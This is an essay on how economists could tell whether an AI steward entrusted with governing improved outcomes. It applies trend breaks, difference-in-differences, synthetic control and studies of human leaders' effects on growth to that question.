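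It is much harder to say what the goals contributed to this. McArthur wrote in the same paper that "progress toward the Goals is not the same as progress because of the Goals", and he and Rasmussen repeat the warning in their joint work. They attribute 7.7 million of the lives saved to progress on HIV/AIDS. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a year of AIDS drugs for $350, when the usual price had been more than $10,000. The goals may have helped raise the money that bought these drugs, but they didn't produce the price cut. The trend is also doubtful, because new HIV infections had already peaked in the 1990s. Deaths would have stopped rising at some point even without treatment, so projecting the 1990s rise in deaths forward counts too many lives as saved.

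The differences between targets are more informative than the total. McArthur and Rasmussen found the strongest results in areas such as AIDS and child health, where donors spent heavily in those years. They found mixed results on hunger, clean water and sanitation, and no systematic acceleration on the environment. This is evidence against the view that setting a goal is enough to speed up progress, since progress should then have accelerated on most targets. The pattern fits the view that the goals worked by attracting money, but also the view that the money would have come anyway.

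An AI steward would be a much bigger change than a list of targets like the Millennium Development Goals, so its effect might be easier to see. But it would also change nearly everything at once, so an analyst couldn't compare the policies it changed with the ones it left alone. An early start date can also give a steward credit for progress made before it took over. The Millennium Development target for child mortality was a two-thirds cut between 1990 and 2015, but the goals were set around 2000, so about ten years of earlier progress counted towards it.

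### Taking power in a crisis

People are most likely to hand over power when they have just governed badly. After a war or a financial collapse, the case for an AI steward would be most persuasive, but conditions would probably have improved no matter who governed.

Pritchett and Summers found that slumps persist much less than booms. When a country's growth was above average, 44 percent of the difference carried over into the next decade, but when it was below average, only 6.5 percent did. If a country's income per person shrank by 2 percent a year for a decade while the average country's grew by 2 percent, the best guess for its next decade is growth of about 1.7 percent a year. If a steward took over between those decades, we would expect annual growth to rise by about 3.7 percentage points even if the steward did nothing.

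A crisis also distorts the fitted line. Suppose an index of income would have risen by 2 points a year for ten years, from 100 to 118, but a crisis leaves it 10 points below that path in each of the last two years. A straight line fitted to these figures has a slope of only about 1 point a year, because the two bad years pull its end down. If a steward then takes over and the index returns to its old path, it will reach 138 ten years after the last bad year. The fitted line projects about 122, so the analyst credits the steward with about 16 points, although the crisis lowered the index by only 10.

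Economists know this problem well from evaluating IMF programmes, in which the IMF lends to governments that agree to change their policies. Governments seldom ask for these loans in good years. Morris Goldstein and Peter Montiel described the consequences in the IMF's research journal in 1986. Comparing a country before and after a programme credits the programme with everything else that changed, including a fall in oil prices or a recovery that had already begun. Comparing the country with those that didn't borrow is misleading for a different reason, since they were usually in less trouble to begin with.

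Goldstein and Montiel's remedy was to estimate how governments without a programme adjust their policies when conditions worsen, and use that pattern to predict what the borrowers would have done alone. This is a clear improvement, but it can still mislead if governments that ask for help differ in ways the data don't capture, such as how determined they are to reform. The remedy isn't available for a world steward because there are no other worlds in similar trouble from which to estimate the pattern.

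A steward's supporters could reply that some crises don't pass on their own, and that people might have handed over power precisely because they faced one of these. That could be right, and a steward that prevents a collapse deserves credit for it. But a recovery alone doesn't show that the steward prevented a collapse. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and grew by about 6 percent in 2021, so an AI installed at the start of 2021 could have been credited with a recovery that happened without one.

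### A break without a handover

Trends also break for reasons unrelated to who governs. In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how well its models had learned to predict text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two line segments to the results for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

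In the regression, β1 is −0.022 and β3 is −0.134. After nine months, the new line was about 0.10 below the old one, a gain that would have taken more than four years at the old pace. If OpenAI had put an AI in charge of its research that February, this would have looked like very strong evidence in the AI's favour.

The steep part of the trend may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research all at once with computing power to spare. On this account, the earlier trend was unusually flat and the later steep rise is partly catching up. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation.

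The choice of measure also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training improved the models a great deal. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of AI capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. An analyst using one of those indices would have found no break to credit to a new manager.

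Analysts can also easily find breaks that aren't real. As a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* observes, a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst has extra parameters to adjust. A fairer test is to fit each candidate curve to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of AI capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by models trained to reason before answering. This kind of test can establish that a trend changed, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

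### Growth that AI would have brought anyway

Even if growth accelerates after a handover and everyone agrees that AI is the cause, the steward may not deserve the credit. This is because a trend fitted to the decades before advanced AI gives only the unaided-human baseline, which reflects very little of what people would have achieved with the same AI as a tool.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The median respondent in each group expected it to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with typical long-run forecasts of 1.7 percent. Experts expected around 4 percent in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The researchers described what AI could do in each scenario and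 told respondents to allow for regulation and social norms that might slow its use, so most respondents presumably pictured people still in charge.

If an AI steward took over and the American economy grew by 4 percent a year for twenty years, it would end up 56 percent larger than under the old forecast of 1.7 percent, but no larger than those experts expect it to be with very capable AI in human hands.

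The experts could easily be wrong about the 4 percent. Karger and colleagues describe Daron Acemoglu's finding that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and other work that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. In their survey, experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. More evidence of rapid AI progress therefore wouldn't settle what the human-led baseline should be.

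An interrupted time series can't separate the effect of rule by AI from the effect of very capable AI either, if the handover comes soon after AI becomes capable enough to govern. Both would enter the data at almost the same time, so β2 and β3 would measure their combined effect. However many years of records people kept, the effect of rule by AI would not be what economists call identified, because the data and the stated assumptions would not be enough to determine it.

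If people governed themselves for twenty years with very capable AI before handing anything over, the trend before the handover would include much of AI's effect under human government. A later change of slope would then be better evidence about the steward's own effect. Without that long record, an analyst would need, for comparison, a country that had the same AI and kept governing itself.

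## Comparison countries and synthetic control

If one region hands its government to an AI steward while its neighbours keep governing themselves, with the same AI systems as tools, the neighbours' outcomes are evidence of how the region would have fared without the handover. They are usually better evidence than the region's own past, because the neighbours go through the same recessions, epidemics and AI breakthroughs at the same time. But neighbours differ, and an analyst can make the steward look good by picking ones that did badly, much as a seller of forest-carbon credits gains by comparing their forest with ones that loggers are clearing fast.

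The choice of neighbours also determines the baseline. Neighbours that use AI as a tool give a human-led baseline, while those with little advanced AI give one closer to the unaided-human baseline.

### One comparison at a time

Take an invented score for how well people live, measured twice before the handover and once after it:

| | Earlier | Just before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
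| Region with the steward | 60 | 66 | 80 |
| Neighbour A | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| Neighbour B | 70 | 78 | 86 |

Under the steward, the region ends up 22 points ahead of A and 6 points behind B. Neither gap is a good estimate of the steward's effect, because the region was already 12 points ahead of A and 12 behind B when the steward took over. Difference-in-differences removes these old gaps by comparing changes instead of levels:

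effect = (region after − region before) − (neighbour after − neighbour before)

With A as the neighbour, this gives 14 − 4 = 10 points. With B it gives 14 − 8 = 6.

New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. In a famous use of the method, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase. Employment per restaurant rose by about 0.6 full-time jobs in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania, so they estimated that the higher wage had added about 2.8 jobs per restaurant. Most of that figure comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, and the estimate depends on the assumption that employment in New Jersey's restaurants would have fallen by the same amount without the increase.

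This is the parallel-trends assumption. For the steward, it means that without a handover the region's score would have changed by the same amount as the neighbour's. Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, write it as a model of the average outcome without treatment:

Y = βX + γt

Here X stands for everything that makes places differ, measured or not, and t is time. The effect of X can't change over time, and the passage of time must affect every place equally. So the region can be richer or better educated than its neighbour, as long as this doesn't make it grow faster.

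Although nobody can check the assumption for the years after the handover, an analyst can check whether the places moved in parallel before it. They did not, since the region gained 6 points in that period while A gained 4 and B gained 8.

### Building a synthetic region

An equal mixture of A and B would have gained 6 points, like the region. *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods* (Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik, 2021) traces the use of such mixtures to a 2003 study of terrorism in the Basque Country by Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal. The Basque Country had been one of Spain's three richest regions, but it became relatively poorer after terrorism intensified in the mid-1970s. Abadie and Gardeazabal compared it with a weighted average of other Spanish regions, which they called a synthetic control. Economists have since applied the method to gun laws, taxes, natural disasters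 and populist leaders.

Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out how it works. The analyst starts with a donor pool, the untreated units that could go into the mixture, and a set of predictors, which are facts that help to forecast the outcome. Earlier values of the outcome are usually among them. Each donor j then gets a weight w_j. No weight can be negative, and together they must sum to one. Among all the weights that satisfy these rules, the analyst picks the ones that minimise

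√( Σ_h v_h × (X_h1 − Σ_j w_j X_hj)² )

X_h1 is the treated unit's value of predictor h, X_hj is donor j's value, and v_h is how much it matters to match that predictor. One way to set the v's is to split the years before the treatment in two, fit weights on the first part for various v's, and keep the v's whose weights best predict the second part. The estimated effect in any later year t is the treated unit's outcome minus the mixture's:

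effect in year t = Y_1t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt

In the example, the predictors are the two scores from before the handover. If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, matching the earlier score requires 50w + 70(1 − w) = 60, so w is 0.5. Equal weights also give 0.5 × 54 + 0.5 × 78 = 66, which matches the later pre-handover score. After the handover, the synthetic region scores 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 86 = 72. The real region scores 80, so the estimated effect is 8.

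Extending the region's old trend would also have given 72, because both donors continued on their earlier trends. The two methods give different estimates when a shock affects the region and its donors alike. If a worldwide recession had left A at 55 and B at 79, the synthetic region would score 67 and the steward's estimated effect would be 13, while the trend line would still give 8. If AI tools had lifted A to 63 and B to 93, the synthetic region would score 78 and the estimated effect would be only 2.

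The rule against negative weights keeps the estimate inside the range of the donors. Ordinary regression also amounts to a weighted combination of donors, but its weights can be negative. Abadie's running example is a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West German incomes. Regression gives Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain negative weights, so faster growth in Greece would lower the estimate of West German income without reunification. The synthetic West Germany is 42 percent Austria, 22 percent United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent Netherlands. Its income per person before reunification was $15,802, against $15,809 for the real West Germany and $13,669 for a simple average of the 16 donors. Since only five countries get any weight, someone who knows Austria well can judge whether the mixture makes sense.

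Abadie argues that synthetic control can work even when places respond with different strengths to the same forces, such as interest rates or new technology. These differences violate the parallel trends assumption. But if a mixture of comparison countries has stayed close to the treated unit through decades of booms and slumps, it probably responds to those forces about as strongly, and we can expect it to go on doing so.

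### Placebo tests

An effect of 8 points is unremarkable if gaps of that size often open between a place and its synthetic version. To find out, the analyst pretends that each donor in turn got the steward, builds a synthetic version of it from the other units, and measures the gap after the handover date. No donor really had a steward, so these placebo gaps show how far the method misses when there is no effect to find. Some donors are hard to match even before the handover. The analyst therefore divides each unit's typical gap after the handover by its typical gap before it, and calculates

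p = (number of units whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's) / (J + 1)

where J is the number of donors. The treated unit counts as one of the units, so p can never be below 1/(J + 1). With two donors the smallest possible value is 1/3, and no result in the example could be convincing by this test. With 19 donors it is 0.05.

A small p-value means that the treated unit's gap is unusual among these units. It gives the chance of a false alarm only if every unit was equally likely to be treated, and countries would not be assigned stewards at random. Abadie concedes that for reunification it is hard even to describe the placebo: "France would reunify with whom?" It is easier to imagine France with a steward, but a country that wants one may differ from France in many ways that also affect its future.

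Cattaneo and colleagues offer prediction intervals as an alternative, which allow for both error in the weights and shocks to the treated unit after the treatment begins. They warn that the uncertainty from these shocks is harder to estimate, and recommend checking how the interval changes under different assumptions about it. For a steward that governs for twenty years, the shocks would probably account for most of the uncertainty.

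### Cigarettes in California

In 1988 California's voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and paid for anti-smoking advertising. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, separates the law's effect from the national decline in smoking by comparing California with a synthetic California built from 38 other states. It leaves out eleven states that had raised tobacco taxes or started large programmes of their own. It estimates that by 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than they would have without the law.

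Illenberger and colleagues reanalysed these data because they suspected a bias from regression to the mean. Matching on past outcomes tends to select donors partly for their luck. Suppose the region handed to the steward usually scores 66 and most of its neighbours about 60. A neighbour that scores 66 just before the handover is probably having an unusually good spell. Its score will tend to fall back afterwards, opening a gap that looks like an effect of the steward.

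They measured the size of this problem with simulated data in which the treatment had no effect. Each run had one treated unit and 40 controls, with four measurements before the treatment and four after. A test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 16 percent of the time when the treated unit's true average was one standard deviation above the controls'. The rate reached 40 percent when the difference was five standard deviations and each year's random variation was independent of the last. No mixture of the controls could match a unit that far above them, and Abadie advises against using the method then, so the 40 percent rate isn't a fair test of careful practice. The 16 percent rate is more worrying. The rate stayed close to 5 percent for difference-in-differences without matching, and for matching a single control on its earlier trend instead of its level.

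The correction only slightly lowered the estimate of California's average reduction in smoking between 1989 and 2000, from 21.25 packs a year to 20.76. But the p-value rose from 2/39 to 4/39, because two more states had gaps at least as large as California's. The law probably reduced smoking by about this much, though the evidence is somewhat weaker than it first appeared.

The direction of the bias would depend on where the steward takes over. If the country is normally more prosperous than its donors, the matched donors would include poorer places having a good spell, and the steward would get credit when they slip back. If the country is normally poorer, the matched donors would include richer places having a bad spell, and their recovery would make the steward look worse. After a handover during a crisis, synthetic control can credit the steward with an ordinary recovery, just as a trend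 line can, because the matched donors may be permanently as poor as the country has just become. A long record before the handover makes these errors smaller, since good and bad luck tend to average out.

### Abadie's conditions for a steward

Most of Abadie's conditions for synthetic control apply to any comparison between places, and a steward would make nearly all of them harder to meet.

Synthetic control needs donor countries that the treatment doesn't affect. If a steward governs all of humanity, there are none, so the method can't estimate the steward's effect. If it governs one country, others qualify as donors only while they govern themselves and aren't affected by the steward, for example through trade with the governed country or medicines borrowed from it. The California study excluded eleven states because they had adopted similar policies. If one successful handover led to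 many more, the donor pool would shrink every year, and the countries that still refused might be too unusual to make a good comparison.

The treated unit also has to lie within the donors' range, or close to it. If the region in the example had scored 90 before the handover, no average of A and B could have matched it. The first country to accept a steward might well be extreme, perhaps because it uses far more AI than any other or because its government has collapsed. Abadie suggests that an analyst who can't match levels can sometimes match growth rates instead. But this assumes that a country's level doesn't affect its growth, and many economists expect poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. Yearly growth rates are also noisier than levels, which makes a match by chance more likely.

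Synthetic control assumes that people don't react to the treatment before it starts. With a steward they almost certainly would, because a handover would be a major political event. Some firms and families would leave, others would arrive, and ministries would probably let the AI run some of their work on trial. Abadie recommends moving the start date back to before anyone reacted. This does little harm, because the method lets the effect vary from year to year, and any added years before the effect begins will show no gap. When he moves the start date for German reunification back to 1980, the synthetic West Germany still stays close to the real one until a gap appears around 1990. With a gradual handover, though, the right start date could be many years before the official one.

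Abadie also wants the mixture to have stayed close to the treated unit over a long period before the treatment, because a mixture can fit a short record by luck. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2024), in *Synthetic Controls in Action*, warn that a close fit to a volatile series over a few years is probably over-fitting. Adding donors can make this worse, because it gives the analyst more ways to fit the noise. They recommend leaving some of the years before the treatment out of the fitting and checking whether the mixture predicts them.

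National income statistics go back many decades, so an analyst assessing a steward could have a long record for matching countries. But nearly all of it would come from economies without advanced AI. Two countries that reacted in the same way to high interest rates in the 1980s might react very differently once AI can do most office work. The analyst could limit the comparison to the years since AI became powerful, but these might be too few to rule out a match by chance.

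Finally, the effect has to be large compared with the outcome's ordinary fluctuations. A steward's effect on income could easily be large enough. Only fluctuations specific to the region matter, because the donors also experience shocks that hit every country. An effect of 8 points is clear if the synthetic region is usually off by 1 point, but can't be detected if it is usually off by 10. The prevention of rare disasters is much harder to detect. Suppose the steward's main achievement is to prevent a war that had a 2 percent chance of happening each decade. After ten years the donors will probably have had no such war either, and the estimated effect will be zero.

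### Close fits that happen by accident

A long and close match can still be a coincidence. Shi, Xi and Xie (2025), in *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data*, call this a spurious synthetic control. Incomes in most countries have grown for decades, often for separate reasons, such as better schools in one and a growing workforce in another. A weighted average of growing series can closely fit another growing series even if they are unrelated, in which case there is no reason to expect the match to continue after the fitting period.

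Their remedy is to split each country's income into a long-run trend and the fluctuations around it. They project the treated country's trend from its own past and use the donors only for the fluctuations, which countries are more likely to share. In one check they pretended that Germany reunified in 1975. Over the next fifteen years, a conventional synthetic control based only on past incomes drifted somewhat below West Germany's real income, even though no reunification had taken place. Their version stayed close. They acknowledge that the original study of reunification, which also matched on schooling, trade and other predictors, does well in its own placebo test.

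This remedy looks less useful for evaluating a steward than for evaluating reunification, because it assumes the treated country's old trend continues even as AI advances.

### Iran's oil and the leverage bound

The most instructive failure involves a force that everyone knew about. In early 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian crude oil, and many Iranian banks lost access to the international payments system. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) estimates how these sanctions affected Iran's income per person. The donor pool is 19 developing countries that kept normal relations with the West. The synthetic Iran is 37 percent Mexico, 25 percent Nigeria, 24 percent Thailand and 13 percent Kazakhstan. From 1996 to 2011, its income per person typically differed from Iran's by only about 1.4 percent.

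The sanctions cut Iran's income by about 12 percent in 2012–15 and by about 8 percent from then until 2024, measured against this mixture. But the world oil price fell by more than half after 2014. Oil revenue above the cost of production had averaged 22.9 percent of Iran's economy and only 7.3 percent of synthetic Iran's, so the fall in price would have hurt the real Iran much more, with or without sanctions.

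The close fit didn't reveal the problem because the oil price and general growth had risen together before 2012. A country with a lot of oil and slow growth elsewhere in its economy had nearly the same record as a country with little oil and fast growth elsewhere. Spruk calls a force like this a silent factor. Adding oil dependence as a predictor didn't help, because the standard procedure weights each predictor by how much it improves the earlier fit, and oil's weight was practically zero.

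His leverage bound describes how much harm a small mismatch can do later:

|bias in year t| ≤ κ_t × η

η is the systematic part of the earlier misfit, meaning the part that isn't noise. κ_t, the leverage of year t, measures how far the forces that drive all the countries have moved from the pattern they followed before the treatment. If they keep to the old pattern, κ_t stays small and a good fit remains a good guide. If one of them breaks away, the same small misfit can turn into a large error.

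For Iran, κ was typically 2 before the sanctions, but it reached 14 in 2015 and 31 in 2024. If the whole misfit of 0.014 (in logarithms of income) were systematic, the bias in 2024 could be as large as 31 × 0.014 = 0.43, which would make the estimate of Iran's income without sanctions about 35 percent too low or 54 percent too high. The actual bias may be much smaller than this worst case, but a close fit does not rule out an error this large by 2024.

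To correct for oil, Spruk used the donors to estimate how much each extra point of oil dependence had reduced growth since 2011. For this step he added Azerbaijan and Angola, which depend on oil more than Iran does, because none of the original 19 donors does. For 2018–24, each point lowered income by about 1.3 percent. Multiplying that by the 15.5-point gap between Iran and its synthetic version gives more than twice the loss that the standard method had attributed to sanctions.

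The loss of about 12 percent in 2012–15 remains after this correction and every other adjustment Spruk tried. For 2018–24, the correction turns the estimated loss into a gain of about 11 percent. Spruk doesn't believe that estimate either, because leverage is so high by then, and he concludes that the long-run effect is not identified with these donors. The early loss is better supported, but it is statistically distinguishable from zero only if at most a fifth to two-fifths of the earlier misfit was systematic.

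### AI as the next silent factor

AI could distort an estimate of a steward's effect, as oil distorted the estimate for Iran. Suppose a region's score rises by 3 points a year before the handover, with 2 points coming from AI and 1 from everything else. Donor C gains the same amounts from the same sources. Donor D uses no AI and gains all 3 points in other ways. Either donor, or any mixture of them, matches the region perfectly before the handover. Then, at about the time of the handover, AI suddenly improves and its contribution rises from 2 points a year to 8. Without a steward, the region would now gain 9 points a year, as C does, while D still gains 3. An analyst who used D as the comparison would credit the steward with 6 points a year even if it had done nothing.

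The timing in this example is plausible, since a handover may follow soon after a jump in AI's abilities. The first country to accept a steward would probably also rely on AI more than most. It could then lie outside the donors' range for AI use, as Iran did for oil, and no weighted average of the donors could match it. In that case, the steward would get credit for the extra growth if AI makes countries richer, or blame for the extra harm if AI mainly puts people out of work.

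Spruk's advice for oil applies fairly well to AI. An analyst should measure how exposed each country is to AI before the handover, perhaps by the share of paid work that AI could do, and report how far the synthetic country's exposure falls below the treated country's. Ideally, some donors would be at least as exposed as the treated country. Exposure has to be measured before the handover because a steward would presumably expand the use of AI enormously, and that expansion would partly be the steward's effect.

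This would still miss anything peculiar to the treated country. In one of Spruk's simulations, the treated unit reacts to a hidden shock more strongly than its exposure predicts. None of the estimators he tested removes the resulting bias, and his diagnostics can't detect it. A country whose people are unusually trusting of AI might pose the same problem. That trust might have led them to accept a steward, but it might also have led them to make far better use of AI tools than their neighbours even without one.

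## How well outcomes can be credited to human leaders

Human rulers are the best available test of these methods. Since the Second World War, well over a hundred countries have changed leaders more than a thousand times in total, so economists have many cases to compare. They have mostly studied economic growth, because nearly every country records it. If they can't tell which presidents and dictators were good for growth, they will struggle to tell whether an AI steward is, unless its effect is much larger.

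### Leaders who died in office

Leaders seldom leave office at random. Voters tend to remove them in recessions, and coups are rarer when the economy is booming, so growth may change around the time a new leader takes over for reasons unrelated to that leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of a heart attack has little to do with the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because assassins may be reacting to events, and some deaths for which they couldn't estimate the change in growth, which left 57 deaths to study.

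For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after. These averages would differ somewhat by luck even if leaders made no difference. If leaders do matter, the changes should vary more than luck predicts:

variance of the change = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

The first term represents luck, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and T is five years. In the second term, θ is the effect on growth of a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality, and ρ is the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's.

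The changes had 31 percent more variance than chance alone would produce. With σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, θ is √(0.31 × 6²/5), or about 1.5 points of growth a year. For autocrats, θ was 2.1 points, and Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. They also found no unusual changes when they repeated the test with each death moved five or six years earlier, which supports the result.

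A death in office replaces one ruler with another, so studying these deaths can show how much rulers differ, but not whether people would do better without a ruler. On average, growth barely changed after these deaths. The equivalent study of AI stewards would compare one steward with the next, which wouldn't help someone decide whether to have a steward at all.

The result also depends on having many deaths to study. By the same formula, luck alone gives the five-year change a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so after a single death growth would have to shift by about 7.4 points a year to stand out from chance. Mozambique's growth shifted by more than that, from an average of −7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, to 2.4 percent a year afterwards. But his successor also moved towards free markets and peace with the insurgents, and one case can't show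 how much of the recovery would have come anyway.

### Shuffling the terms

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, point out that an unexpected death may itself disrupt an economy, which would make leaders look more important than they are. Jones and Olken partly guarded against this by repeating their test without the first year or two after each death. Berry and Fowler use every change of leader instead of relying on deaths. They measure how much of the variation in growth is explained by who was in office. Then they shuffle the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of each term, and measure again.

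The shuffling is necessary because outcomes drift over time whoever is in charge. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors so that they no longer matched who had governed, the mayors still appeared to account for 61 percent of the variation in employment across cities. An analyst who looked only at the real terms could easily have taken a similar figure as proof that mayors matter.

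National leaders' real terms accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation in growth, and shuffled terms accounted for 24.4 percent on average. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles accounted for more than the real order, so leaders almost certainly differ in ways that affect growth, or at least growth changes when leaders change. Berry and Fowler found little sign of this in countries that were always democracies. American governors had no detectable effect on income or employment, but they did affect state revenue and property crime. A leader's effect may be easier to find in things the government controls fairly directly than in the whole economy.

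Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year. The second figure closely matches Jones and Olken's, but Berry and Fowler seem to get it by multiplying the standard deviation of growth, 6.0 points, by 24 percent. If leaders accounted for 24 percent of the variance in the usual sense, the figure would be √0.24 × 6.0, or 2.9 points. In their simulations, Berry and Fowler seem to define the percentage differently, in a way that implies a little under 2 points. Leaders matter under all of these interpretations, but the size of their effect is less certain than the agreement between the two studies suggests.

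### Which leaders were good for growth

Knowing that leaders matter doesn't tell anyone whether a particular leader did well. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to find out for every national leader since 1950, using a method that education researchers developed to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. After removing each region's average growth in each year, they treat what remains as the sum of a leader effect, a country effect and luck. Their estimate of the leader effect is

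leader's contribution = ψ × (growth under this leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the other leaders' record is a poor guide to the country's normal growth. The factor ψ shrinks the estimate towards zero when luck could easily have produced the leader's record:

ψ = σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_C²(1 − γ) + σ_ε²/T)

Here σ_L is how much leaders differ, σ_C is how much countries differ, σ_ε is how much luck varies from year to year, and T is the number of years a leader is in office.

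Suppose a country grows 4 percentage points a year faster than its region during a leader's five years in office, and 1 point a year faster under its other leaders. With typical values of 1.5 points for σ_L, 1 for σ_C, 5 for σ_ε and 0.57 for γ, ψ is about 0.29. The leader's estimated contribution is then 0.29 × (4 − 0.57 × 1), or about 1 point a year. The 95 percent range runs from −1.5 to 3.5 points, so the leader may have slowed growth, even though nearly everyone would praise this record.

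Easterly and Pennings tested the method on simulated leaders whose true effects they knew. Estimates based on average growth in office were typically off by 3.2 points. Assuming that every leader was equally good was more accurate, with a typical error of 1.5 points. Even the best method was off by about 1.3 points.

With real data, the contributions of 602 of 646 leaders were indistinguishable from zero. Among the other 44 leaders, 26 had positive contributions and 18 had negative ones. The 26 include several celebrated autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, Park Chung Hee of South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek of Taiwan. Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, has the highest estimate, although Botswana held elections and counts as an autocracy here only because it falls below a strict cutoff. Income per person grew by 9.6 percent a year under Khama, and his estimated contribution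 was 3.3 percentage points of that.

Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, is not among the 44. China's growth was very erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method gives too little credit to a leader who changes a country permanently, because the benefits continue under later leaders and make the original reformer look ordinary. The method would also give too little credit to a steward that governed for ten years and left behind much better institutions.

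A leader whose estimate stands out from the noise didn't necessarily cause the result. Dwight Eisenhower is on the negative list partly because the method compares him with leaders in Europe, which was growing fast after the war. Raoul Cédras of Haiti has the worst estimate, mainly because other countries imposed crippling sanctions after his coup. He arguably deserves the blame, but a method based on growth figures can't determine that. In the published version, Easterly and Pennings (2025) revise how they calculate uncertainty and again find that relatively few leaders stand out.

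### The search for benevolent autocrats

People usually identify benevolent autocrats by looking for fast growth and then crediting whoever was in power. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) defines them this way, as undemocratic leaders who receive credit for high growth. This weakens the argument, often made by admirers of Lee Kuan Yew, that a wise ruler with few constraints can do more for people than a democracy can. A similar argument for AI stewards would have the same problem if it were based on these rulers.

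*Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat*, a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, explains why studying only the successes makes autocracy look good for growth. Growth varies more under autocracy, so the fastest-growing countries tend to be autocracies, but so do the ones with the worst collapses. Looking only at the successes leaves out rulers like Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic.

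A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection can be. If autocracies and democracies both grow by 2 percent a year on average, but with standard deviations of 3 and 1.5 percentage points, then about 6.7 percent of autocracies will grow faster than 6.5 percent a year, compared with 0.13 percent of democracies. Autocracies would be about fifty times as likely to grow this fast, even though the average person would be no better off under them. They would also be about fifty times as likely to shrink by more than 2.5 percent a year.

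Explaining the autocrats' different results by calling the successful ones benevolent and the failures malevolent is circular, because the labels are based on growth. Easterly also finds that growth varies much more within a leader's term than between leaders, especially under autocracy, which is hard to explain by the leader's character. Part of the gap between autocracies and democracies may instead come from how well each absorbs external shocks.

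Rizio and Skali, quoted in the blog post *Against Benevolent Dictators* (2019), found that autocrats with good growth records were no more common than chance would predict, while those with bad records were significantly more common. Growth under the successful autocrats did not differ significantly from growth just before they took power, so they had largely inherited it. This is strong evidence against the belief that autocrats generally raise growth, but it doesn't rule out that a few did, and Lee may well have been one of them.

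Growth is also a poor measure of benevolence, because an autocrat may want growth to stay in power. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, therefore also looks at other development outcomes, reasoning that a ruler who cared more than most about the general population would improve those as well.

Economists can also compare kinds of autocracy without judging any one ruler. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) ask whether growth is slower when power belongs to one person rather than to a party or other institution. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the answer depends on the measure of personal rule, but any growth penalty is usually concentrated in personalist dictatorships. Dictatorships with stronger institutions did not consistently grow more slowly than democracies. This suggests considering an AI steward's constraints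 as well as its ability.

### Populists as a group

Measuring the average effect of many similar leaders is easier than judging each one. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2024) examined about 1,500 leaders in 60 countries to identify the 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020 whom they studied in *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023). Fifteen years after a populist took office, income per person was 10 percent lower than in a plausible counterfactual without a populist.

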